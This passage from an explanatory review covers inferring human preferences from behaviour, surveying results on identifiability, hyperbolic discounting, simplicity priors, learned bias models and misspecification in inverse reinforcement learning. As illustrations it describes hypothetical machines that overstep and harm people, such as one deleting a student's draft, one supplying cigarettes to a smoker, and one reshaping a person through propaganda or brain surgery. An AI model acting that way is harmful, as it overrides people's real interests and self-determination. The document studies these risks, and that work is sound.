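If γ did equal d(1)/d(0), which is 1/2 here, the patient person would be indifferent to the loan too. Even then, the ambiguity can remain, because the first person should go home at once while their card-loving double should still buy the card. More generally, a companion theorem shows that some environment will produce this ambiguity unless the two discount functions agree at every delay that can occur.

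These worst-case results show that a misleading rival reward function exists, but not how plausible it is. An observer could reasonably dismiss a reward function that assigns −28 to going home. It is harder to dismiss one in which the person likes owning a gym card and dislikes exercise. Either judgment would rely on what the observer already knows about people.

### Choices that would tell the two people apart

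Suppose we offer both people a new choice at the start. They can take a binding course, in which they buy the membership and must exercise, or a card without gym access. The first person values the course at 1 and the card at −1. The second values the course at 0.5 and the card at 1. With β = 1, the first would choose the course 88% of the time and the second 38%, so a few dozen choices would probably be enough to tell them apart. Field experiments that let people limit their own phone use collect similar choices.

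With unlimited data, the offer would reveal the rewards exactly, provided that going home is worth 0 and the observer knows the discount function. Let w be the reward for exercising and b the benefit. The original behaviour gives w + b/2 = −1. The new offer gives w/2 + b/3 = v, where v is how much more the person values the course than the card. Together these give b = 12v + 6. The first person has v = 2 and so b = 30, and the second has v = −0.5 and so b = 0. But an error of 0.1 in measuring v becomes an error of 1.2 in b.

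This test would miss the loan, since both options include it. Detecting it would require a change in timing, such as a gym that opens one step later. The person would then count the repayment at a third of its value and find the loan attractive.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general result about combining environments. Their agents discount exponentially and have a slight taste for varying their choices, which leads to a version of the Boltzmann rule. For one environment, they show that an observed policy π fits

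f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

for any function v whatever, where f is the reward, λ sets the amount of noise and v(s) is the total future value of being in state s. With n states and m actions there are n × m rewards to find, but only n × (m − 1) independent choice probabilities to find them from, so n numbers remain free. A second environment supplies another n × (m − 1) probabilities and no new rewards. If the two differ enough, either in what actions lead to or in the discount factor, at most one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant.

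"Enough" here means that any way of moving reward between the present and the future would be detectable in at least one of the two environments. Cao and colleagues add that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. The gym's factor of 12 is an example of this. Their theorem doesn't cover hyperbolic discounters, so the binding course is one encouraging example and doesn't guarantee the same result in other environments.

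Other papers make different assumptions about the data. Rawat and Rust report that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that sufficiently varied environments can let an observer predict behaviour in a new one without identifying the whole reward function. That may be all a machine needs to help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that the learner can choose the environments. For a reward defined on d states and a tolerance of ε, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds just a few more. But the learner must be free to choose any environment, which would be difficult with a person and a gym.

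Alternatively, we can fix some rewards by assumption. Economists often choose an "anchor action" in each state and treat its reward as known. Readers of serial fiction can always stop reading, so a researcher might set the value of stopping to zero. In the gym, going home can serve as the anchor for the first two states, which rules out the loan. The state after exercise has only one action, so we would also have to know the benefit of exercise. If a doctor could tell us it was 30, we could work out the other rewards. If we wrongly assumed it was 0, we would recover the second person's rewards and still fit the first person's behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

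Nobody is likely to know the discount function exactly, either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) includes a small test with two agents who shared a reward function but had different discount factors. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward function reproduced the agents' behaviour, and about 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. In the paper's fuller tests, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour, so the problem may shrink with more varied agents.

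Finishing a task close to its deadline, such as filing a tax return on the last day, is poor evidence of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who can complete a task at any time before a deadline, with a net benefit that varies at random from period to period. If the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, some distribution of benefits will explain the data under any degree of present bias, including none, whether the agent is sophisticated or fully naive. If the observer does not know the planner at all, even more explanations are possible.

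### Why patience is a further premise

Even if better data determined the rewards, treating the patient ranking as the idealised preference would still be a normative assumption, as it was in the donut model. Skalse and Abate note that when preferences change over time, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

One argument for a patient ranking is consistency. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals, so anyone who thinks an idealised preference should be stable over time has a reason to adopt it. But this leaves the discount factor γ open, and two consistent rankings can disagree. At γ = 0.9 the first person should exercise, and at γ = 0.5 they should go home.

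We might instead side with the earlier self, who makes plans before temptation arrives, but the result can depend on how much earlier we ask. Take a third invented person, for whom buying is worth 1, exercising −3 and the benefit 4. If naive, they behave exactly like the other two. At the start, they value exercise at −3/2 + 4/3, slightly below zero, so they would turn down the binding course in favour of the card. Asked two steps sooner, they would value it at −3/4 + 4/5, slightly above zero, and would sign up. Exercise also ranks higher without discounting, because the benefit of 4 outweighs the cost of 3. So even a resolute agent who carries out their original plan may not choose the option that ranks highest without discounting.

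Skalse and Abate prove that this convergence is general. As a hyperbolic discounter looks at plans from further ahead, the weights on the different steps become nearly equal, and the person eventually prefers whichever plan is better without discounting. Because people reach the undiscounted ranking themselves when they look from far enough ahead, it has a better claim to be their idealised preference than if an economist had imposed it. The result also suggests asking people to choose well in advance. Under the Boltzmann rule, however, those early choices are noisier, because distant rewards are heavily discounted. With β = 1, the first person picks the binding course over the card 88% of the time at the start, 73% of the time ten steps earlier and 53% of the time a hundred steps earlier.

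But planning far ahead doesn't guarantee good judgement. Someone planning next year's exercise has time to think and no temptation to resist, but may have forgotten how miserable the last attempt was. And a woman of eighty who has thought carefully about her health may still prefer a pleasant afternoon now to a fitter body next year. Her discounting could be part of what she values, and in that case correcting it would give her preferences that aren't hers.

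## Why no amount of behaviour separates bias from preference by itself

Skalse and Abate's observer knew exactly how the person planned but still could not identify some of the rewards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that if the observer does not know how the person plans, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. They also argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, does not solve this problem.

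### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and bias. (A behavioural model is an observer's assumption about somebody's planner.) A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning someone with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as the person does.

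They consider the best case for the observer, in which it already knows π completely. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so π covers what the person would do after any experience and how they would answer any question, and watching the person for longer would add nothing.

By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. This holds because one possible planner returns π for every reward function. The second part of the theorem is that for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π. This is true by definition, since "p can produce π" means that p returns π for some reward function.

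The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it shows that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function. An observer who assumes the wrong planner may not notice the mistake, because some reward function will fit the behaviour as long as that planner could have produced it. New environments helped in the gym membership example only because the observer knew the planner. They add nothing here, because π already includes what the person would do in every environment.

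### The smoker again

Suppose the smoker now lights up every time. At least three descriptions of her fit:

| Description | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and fond of smoking | 1 | −1 | Takes the better action | Supplying cigarettes |
| Anti-rational and averse to smoking | −1 | 1 | Takes the worse action | Taking cigarettes away |
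| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes by rote | Nothing makes a difference |

No behaviour can show that a smoker isn't anti-rational, meaning that she reliably does what is worst for her. She might cross town in the rain for cigarettes when the local shop is shut, but an anti-rational person would do that too. She might tell her doctor that she would like to stop, but speaking is also an action. If she is rational and fond of smoking, she may say it because she likes to please her doctor, and if she is anti-rational, she may say it because she hates saying it. Most people would probably say that she values her health and gives in to temptation, but that description fits her behaviour no better than the others.

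*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a less contrived example of the same problem. A user repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. Suppose two options succeed 40% and 60% of the time, but the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user then experiences success rates of 70% and 80%. An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, and whose options really do succeed 70% and 80% of the time, will make every choice with the same probabilities as the biased user, so an observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two users apart.

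Biechy and colleagues also show that intervening can help an observer detect some biases. The observer makes one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with strong confirmation bias who already expects success reads the failures as successes and keeps choosing it. The test works because the researchers allow only two kinds of user and specify the bias in advance. If the user could be any kind of planner, one who kept choosing the failing option might simply like it.

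### How much a cautious machine could still lose

A machine that cannot rule out any reward function might at least try to limit the damage. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a theorem that shows how little caution can achieve. Write σ for the machine's policy. Its regret is the difference between the most reward anyone could obtain under R and the reward that σ obtains:

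Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R)

As Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem, for every policy σ,

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ · max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R).

So whatever the machine does, under some reward function it does at least half as badly as the worst policy could do under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M be the highest total reward any policy can obtain under R, m the lowest, and V the total σ obtains. The regret of σ under R is M − V. Under −R, the highest possible total is −m and σ obtains −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound.

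In the smoker example, a machine that supplies cigarettes has a regret of 0 if the smoker likes smoking and 2 if she dislikes it. Withholding them reverses these figures. A machine that decides by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case, half the maximum. This is a worst-case result and does not show that smokers are often anti-rational.

Even the right reward function, R, could lead to behaviour that people would object to. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can replace a person's policy, by propaganda or even brain surgery. If the person is at all irrational, a machine built only to maximise R can increase it by turning them into a perfect maximiser of R. The formalism has no term for self-determination, so the person's loss of it doesn't offset this gain.

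### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists always have more explanations than their data can tell apart, and they usually prefer the simple ones. An anti-rational smoker sounds far-fetched, so a preference for simplicity might be expected to exclude her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity: K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that are compatible with any policy π:

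- the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the rewards are, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- the anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

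Like the trivial reward function that Rawat and Rust describe, the greedy pair fits perfectly because it copies the behaviour into the rewards.

To see why these pairs are simple, take any compatible pair (p, R), including the true one. Applying p to R produces π, so a program for the pair needs only one more instruction to become a program for π. A few more lines turn a program for π into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for example, needs a rule that returns 1 if the action is the one π would take and 0 otherwise, and a loop that finds the action with the highest number. If all these additions take at most c bits, then

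K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair. So the true pair can be simpler than the degenerate ones by at most c bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann also reverse the sign of the rewards. For any planner p, they define −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour π, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) is compatible too. Adding two minus signs turns either pair into the other, so their complexities must be close.

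How much this proves depends on c. Suppose the shortest program for someone's behaviour is 10 million bits long and the additions take 300. Those 300 bits are a negligible share of the length, but under a simplicity prior, a true pair that was 300 bits shorter than a degenerate one would be 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, times more probable. Degenerate pairs can therefore be among the simplest explanations and still be improbable. A referee for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, noted that the constant in the submitted version could be large and asked for an upper bound. The published version leaves the size of c to intuition. The same referee thought that the simplicity result was the main contribution and that the regret bound added little to the earlier theorem.

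The sign-reversed pair is harder to dismiss. A program that finds the lowest number is no longer than one that finds the highest, so reversing the sign may add no complexity, and simplicity gives no reason to prefer either sign.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. We could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't help, because a reward of 0 everywhere is as simple as possible. Requiring a simple planner doesn't help either, because the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but someone could get around this by using the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the other half.

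### What Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove

To show that a simplicity prior would choose wrongly, they must also establish that a reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture this but can't easily prove it, because a proof would need a precise definition of "reasonable", and finding one would probably solve the original problem.

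One argument is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about bias. In anchoring, for example, people offer more for a product if they have just seen an irrelevant high number, such as the last digits of their own social security number. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to give its size for each product and each person. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy planners and makes one at every step under the anti-greedy planner.

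Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other answer. A pair that settles such disagreements contains information about whoever settled them. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

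These arguments make the conjecture plausible, but they have a gap. A reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate equally complex behaviour. If a brain combines something like a reward function with something like a planner, the shortest program for its behaviour might contain both. The degenerate pairs would then also contain both inside π, so the detail about bias would make the reasonable pair barely more complex than the degenerate ones. The long search for a simple method is only weak evidence against this, because nobody has had a complete record of anyone's behaviour to search. But if brains have no such division, the shortest program may have no part that we could call the reward.

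Degenerate explanations are a more serious problem for inferring preferences than for physics. We could construct a similar case in physics, which explains events by laws and initial conditions, by supposing that the universe starts out empty and the only "law" is a list of everything that happens. This is no reason to doubt physics, because a list of past events cannot predict the next experiment. The degenerate pairs, however, predict behaviour in every possible situation as well as the true pair does, and differ from it only in what they imply a machine should do to help.

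Complexity also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their claim is false in some languages, such as one that writes the reasonable pair as the single symbol 0 and all other pairs as very long strings. They exclude such languages by requiring that the steps in their constructions be short to write. This seems fair, since to design a language with a short code for what people really want, someone would already have to know what they want.

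### Why better prediction is not enough

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

Developers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate them. If an engineer always underestimates the cost of tunnels, a perfect model of that engineer will too. To do better, the machine needs a model of the engineer's mistakes to determine which of the engineer's judgements to keep and which to discard. Predictive accuracy cannot show whether this model of mistakes is right, because the machine can predict the engineer equally well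 whether it treats the low estimates as an error or as a sign that the engineer likes tunnels.

Christiano thinks that describing how people fall short of rationality is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. If we ask what the brain is optimising, the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what we are looking for. Simple models of error have been good enough in narrow areas where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. The problem does not arise if a machine only has to match an expert, because it can copy the expert.

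### Looking inside the person

All these results treat behaviour as the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what else might help. A player holds two kings, which make a full house with the cards on the table. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. The two motives give exactly opposite reward functions in this hand.

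If the player were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" actually represents that chance. Brains have no such labels, so a neuroscientist would need assumptions to decide which activity counts as a preference.

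### How people manage it

People routinely distinguish each other's mistakes from their preferences, and they often agree on which are which. Almost everyone regards anchoring as an error, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share normative assumptions, because their theorem applies to people as well as to machines. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) suggests that people understand others by simulating them with a similar brain, which would also explain why people have more trouble understanding someone whose brain works very differently.

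It is an open question whether a machine could learn these assumptions with little human labelling. In the more optimistic of two scenarios described in *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), developers label a few examples, for instance marking a case of anchoring as a bias. Once the machine has a rough idea of what a bias is, it can learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias. Without the labels, a psychology paper is just more human behaviour for the machine to predict.

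In the pessimistic scenario, a few labels are not enough to separate preferences from biases, because the two don't form natural groups. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a preference of taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral ideas about purity draw on disgust. A machine trained on labelled examples would then make large mistakes on cases unlike them, and greater intelligence would not help. Today's chatbots can explain why anchoring is a bias, which fits the optimistic scenario. But anchoring is a textbook example, so a case that nobody has labelled would be a better test.

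In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future less in the plans they approve of than in how they act. If their preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. It is a further normative assumption that the preferences are the same, and another that approval is less biased than action, but a machine using this comparison might need fewer labelled examples. Field studies of Twitter rankings and phone limits similarly compare what people do with what they say they want.

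### Candidate assumptions

| Assumption | What it would rule out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about values are accurate | A smoker who says she wants to stop but is fond of smoking | People lie, and deceive themselves |
| Expressed regret is accurate | A smoker who regrets every cigarette but does not care either way | People are polite, and some regret whatever they choose |
| Irrelevant details do not change what people value | A shopper who likes paying prices close to random numbers | People disagree about what is irrelevant |
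| People act almost optimally on familiar tasks | A person who always does what is worst for them | Some harmful habits are very familiar |

The simplest normative assumption would be to trust everything people say, but Armstrong points out in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017) that people's statements can be dishonest or biased. Training a machine to detect lies requires examples that people have labelled as lies, and those labels are statements that can be dishonest or biased too.

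Regret is a narrower kind of evidence. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. If expressed regret is accurate, they prefer the sword. They could still be anti-rational if they wanted to hide this preference and failed completely. Now suppose they can also influence which gift they get, and they try to get the sword. A person who is anti-rational about everything would have avoided it. To still call them anti-rational in any way, we would have to say that they are rational about getting swords but anti-rational about discussing them, which is more complicated. Once we have made a normative assumption, such as that expressed regret is accurate, simplicity can again help us choose between explanations.

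Deciding which details are irrelevant is hard. Armstrong compares three shoppers who change what they will pay for the same product. One has heard a random number, another has been complimented or insulted by the seller in private, and the third has been complimented or insulted in front of the whole world. Armstrong counts the effect of the random number as a bias, the effect of the public insult as perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult as somewhere in between. The change in price could be the same in all three cases. Even someone who pays again and again to swap A for B, B for C and C for A might just enjoy swapping. We can call this a mistake only if we assume that people don't care about swapping for its own sake.

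Observations cannot test these assumptions, so Armstrong treats them as part of the definition of a person's reward function and judges them by whether that definition seems good. A moral realist could instead regard them as true or false. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* explicitly assumes that people have true preferences and that their answers may obscure those preferences when a cognitive bias is likely.

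Assuming that people act almost optimally on familiar tasks requires no statements from them, and researchers have used a version of this assumption to try to learn an unknown planner from demonstrations. It would rule out that a smoker is anti-rational about everything, since she catches her bus and takes an umbrella when it rains. By itself, it would not rule out that she is indifferent to everything, because then all her actions would be equally good. If we also trust her regret, we can rule that out too, which leaves someone who manages most of her life well but does what is worse for her when there is a cigarette at hand. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by addiction. But she has been lighting cigarettes for as long as she has been catching buses, so we get this answer only if we decide that smoking is not a familiar task.

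## Learning an unknown bias from demonstrations

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, argue against choosing the bias in advance. In their example, a graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. She probably underestimated the work. But an observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting, as in the donut model, might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing. A machine designed to please her might then delete the draft so that she could write it again. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn both the planner and the rewards from demonstrations.

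Shah and colleagues needed some assumptions because an unrestricted planner can reconcile any behaviour with any reward function. They assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar environments, and implemented this by using a single neural network as the planner for every task. This is a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular tasks, but it still doesn't rule out an anti-rational demonstrator. To do that, they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards in some of the tasks.

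### A planner that training can change

The tasks are grids in which an agent moves between squares with different rewards. Value iteration, the standard exact method for planning in such a grid, repeatedly updates each square's value from the values of the squares the agent could reach next. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate ten rounds of this calculation. Training can change the network's weights, and different weights produce different ways of planning, including biased ones.

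The network takes a map and a reward function and returns the probability of each move. It is differentiable, so the researchers can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would affect how well the network predicts the demonstrator's moves. This lets them adjust the weights with the rewards fixed, the rewards with the weights fixed, or both at once.

If the observer knows some of the rewards, the algorithm has three steps:

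1. In 7,000 grids with known rewards, train the network to reproduce the demonstrator's moves.
2. Freeze the network.
3. In 1,000 other grids, adjust the rewards until the frozen network reproduces the moves there.

If the observer knows none of them, it starts from an optimal planner:

1. Simulate an optimal agent in 7,000 grids and train the network to imitate it.
2. With the network frozen, find the rewards that best fit the real demonstrator's moves in 8,000 grids.
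3. Starting from this planner and these rewards, adjust both together to improve the fit.

In the second algorithm, only the starting point keeps the planner close to optimal. Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan in a December 2020 interview that this was just the first approach that came to mind, and agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner might be easier to control.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

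The researchers simulated six kinds of demonstrator: an optimal one, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one that saw only nearby rewards, one that was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one that was underconfident. They simulated each kind with and without Boltzmann noise. To score an inferred reward function, they computed the best policy for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward that policy earned.

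For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents and then froze it, which amounts to assuming a bias model instead of learning one. They also tried an exact planner, a version of value iteration softened just enough to be differentiable. Averaging their results over the six demonstrators in each group gives:

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
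|---|---|---|---|
| Network, optimality assumed | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, Boltzmann rationality assumed | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, bias learned, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, bias learned, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Among the networks, learning the bias did better on average than assuming either model. But when the demonstrators were not noisy, the exact planner beat every network by about nine points, although it modelled five of the six demonstrators incorrectly. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was much smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner. They based this on the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact planner earned 98% of the maximum and both learning algorithms earned less than 89%.

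The results for noisy demonstrators narrow that conclusion. The exact planner earned only 9% when the demonstrator was optimal apart from noise. It evidently did not allow for that much noise, and the paper reports no exact planner that did, so we don't know whether one would also have beaten the networks with these demonstrators.

Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. They added only about three points on average, but far more for the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the algorithm scored about 99% for both the naive and the sophisticated version, compared with 76% and 77% without. Known rewards are therefore especially useful when the bias is temptation, but to supply them for a real person, someone would already have to know what that person wants when not tempted. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two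 tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who wants the prize and maximises expected utility. This would work for some laboratory tasks, but not for choices about cigarettes.

Training the planner and rewards together from scratch, without the optimal starting point, produced inferred rewards that earned 3% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do in new grids. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, while the exact planner predicted only 26%. This illustrates Christiano's warning that accurate prediction does not show that a model has correctly separated mistakes from preferences.

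The test also involved no real people, and it was fairly easy. Shah explained to Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the most rewarding square in the grid, and that a demonstrator who eventually walks to that square reveals it, whatever their bias.

By the time of the interview, Shah no longer accepted the original reason for the project, that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function and so needed the right one. He doubted that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI, and expected such systems to learn what people want mainly by reading, asking questions and checking their plans. He had also come to see Boltzmann rationality as a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and better actions more, though he still expected systems that use it to treat systematic errors as preferences.

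As an example, Shah said that a system should not take someone eating cake as proof that they don't care about their health. Filan objected that a person can care about living a long time and still eat some cake. Whether eating the cake was a lapse depends on a normative assumption, so a better planning network would not settle it.

### How wrong a model of bias may be

Nobody has an exact model of human bias, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans gave the example of someone who keeps forgetting their passwords. A model that leaves out forgetting may infer that this person enjoys resetting passwords.

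They also simulated a person who procrastinates like the one who put off commenting on a friend's paper, but who finishes the task on the last of nine days. After six days, a model that allows only for random error assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finishes it, the model attributes the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate returns almost to where it started.

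A wrong model may even predict better than a nearly correct one. Suppose a student does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys the work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right on all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, it may be right on fewer than 99.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even tiny errors can be serious. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Their theorems cover three kinds of error:

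- If the person's policy differs slightly from the model's, no continuous model, including Boltzmann rationality, can guarantee a distance below 1.
- If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.
- The same is true if the observer is wrong by any amount about what the actions lead to.

The first theorem is easiest to see with someone who is almost indifferent between tea and coffee. If they choose tea 50.1% of the time, a drop to 49.9% would reverse the inferred ranking. Excluding people with weak preferences does not help, because someone with strong preferences can still be almost indifferent between two options when large gains and losses cancel.

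The second theorem relies on the same kind of loan as the gym example. Suppose a shopper gains 951 on entering a shop and loses 1,000 a step later. If her discount factor is 0.95, the visit is worth 951 − 950 = 1 to her, so she goes in. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.94 could explain the same behaviour by a gain of 941, since 941 − 940 is also 1. But a machine that combined the observer's gain of 941 with the correct factor of 0.95 would value the visit at 941 − 950 = −9 and keep her away.

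Errors about the noise level do less harm. Skalse and Abate (2023) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that assuming the wrong noise parameter β in an ordinary Boltzmann model never changes the ranking of policies, because it only rescales the rewards. The ranking can change if the model also includes a temptation of fixed size. In the smoker example, halving β changed the inferred value of smoking from negative to positive.

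### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in a behavioural model by the KL divergence, which is how much lower the average log-probability of the person's actions is under the model than under the person's true policy.

Hong and colleagues also prove that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel, a person can be as close to the assumed model as we like and still lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof uses a person who departs from the model only in extremely narrow ranges around the exact actions in the data, and the researchers think such a case is unlikely in practice.

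Their positive theorem has two main conditions. A single set of reward parameters, θ*, must fit the data best under the true model. And the log-probability of every action must be strongly concave in the parameters, so that it has one peak and falls away on both sides at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. Then the inferred parameters θ̃ satisfy

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL,

where KL is the divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. With unlimited data, there is a short argument for this. No model predicts the person better than their own policy does, so under the assumed model θ̃ can fit better than θ* by at most the KL divergence. Because of the concavity, it must also fit better by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. Together these give the bound.

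In the smoker example, the bound holds even though the observer wrongly infers that smoking is good for her. Suppose her true temptation is 3, so that smoking is worth −0.8 to her, and the observer assumes a temptation of 2. The KL divergence is then about 0.059. Over the relevant range c is 0.09, so the squared error can be at most 1.3. The actual squared error is 1, because the observer infers that smoking is worth 0.2. The machine then supplies cigarettes to someone who would be better off without them.

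This explains much of the apparent conflict with Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues count an error as small if the parameters are close, even when the ranking of policies changes. They also average over possible datasets, while Skalse and Abate consider the worst case. Most importantly, Hong and colleagues require the data to single out one reward function in the set they consider. That rules out the shopper's loan, because a set that included loans of every size would contain many reward functions that fit the data equally well. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, if the set still contains the true one.

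But they doubt that the conditions usually hold. The best-fitting reward function is rarely unique, and they criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving the concavity condition mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues give an example of a small grid in which going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the log-probability has two peaks. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound in such a case could make a catastrophic error without noticing.

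Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, it estimated the pad's position more accurately. Simulated players with other biases gave similar results. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which more accurate models of bias also led to smaller reward errors.

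The evidence for optimism comes mainly from these experiments, because the guarantees can be very loose. In Hong and colleagues' grids, with five actions, a goal worth 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, their formula for a person who discounts at 0.97 guarantees only that the KL divergence is at most 500. But the experiments had just one unknown number, such as the position of the pad, and everyone knew that the players wanted to land on it. With the smoker, both the temptation and the worth of smoking are unknown, so no single answer fits best.

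### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with experience. A new user of a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

If the person is a no-regret learner, their average regret per choice, measured against always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. An observer can then learn which option is best by guessing whatever the person chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's regret after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's regret is at most 1 + f(T). When the person faces several situations, the bound is the number of situations plus f(T).

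The paper proves that such a learner may reveal little about the other options. Someone who watches a thriller every night has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. Any estimate must be far from at least one of these possibilities, so in the worst case the total error grows in proportion to T. The paper proves the same for predicting how likely a Boltzmann-rational person would be to choose each option.

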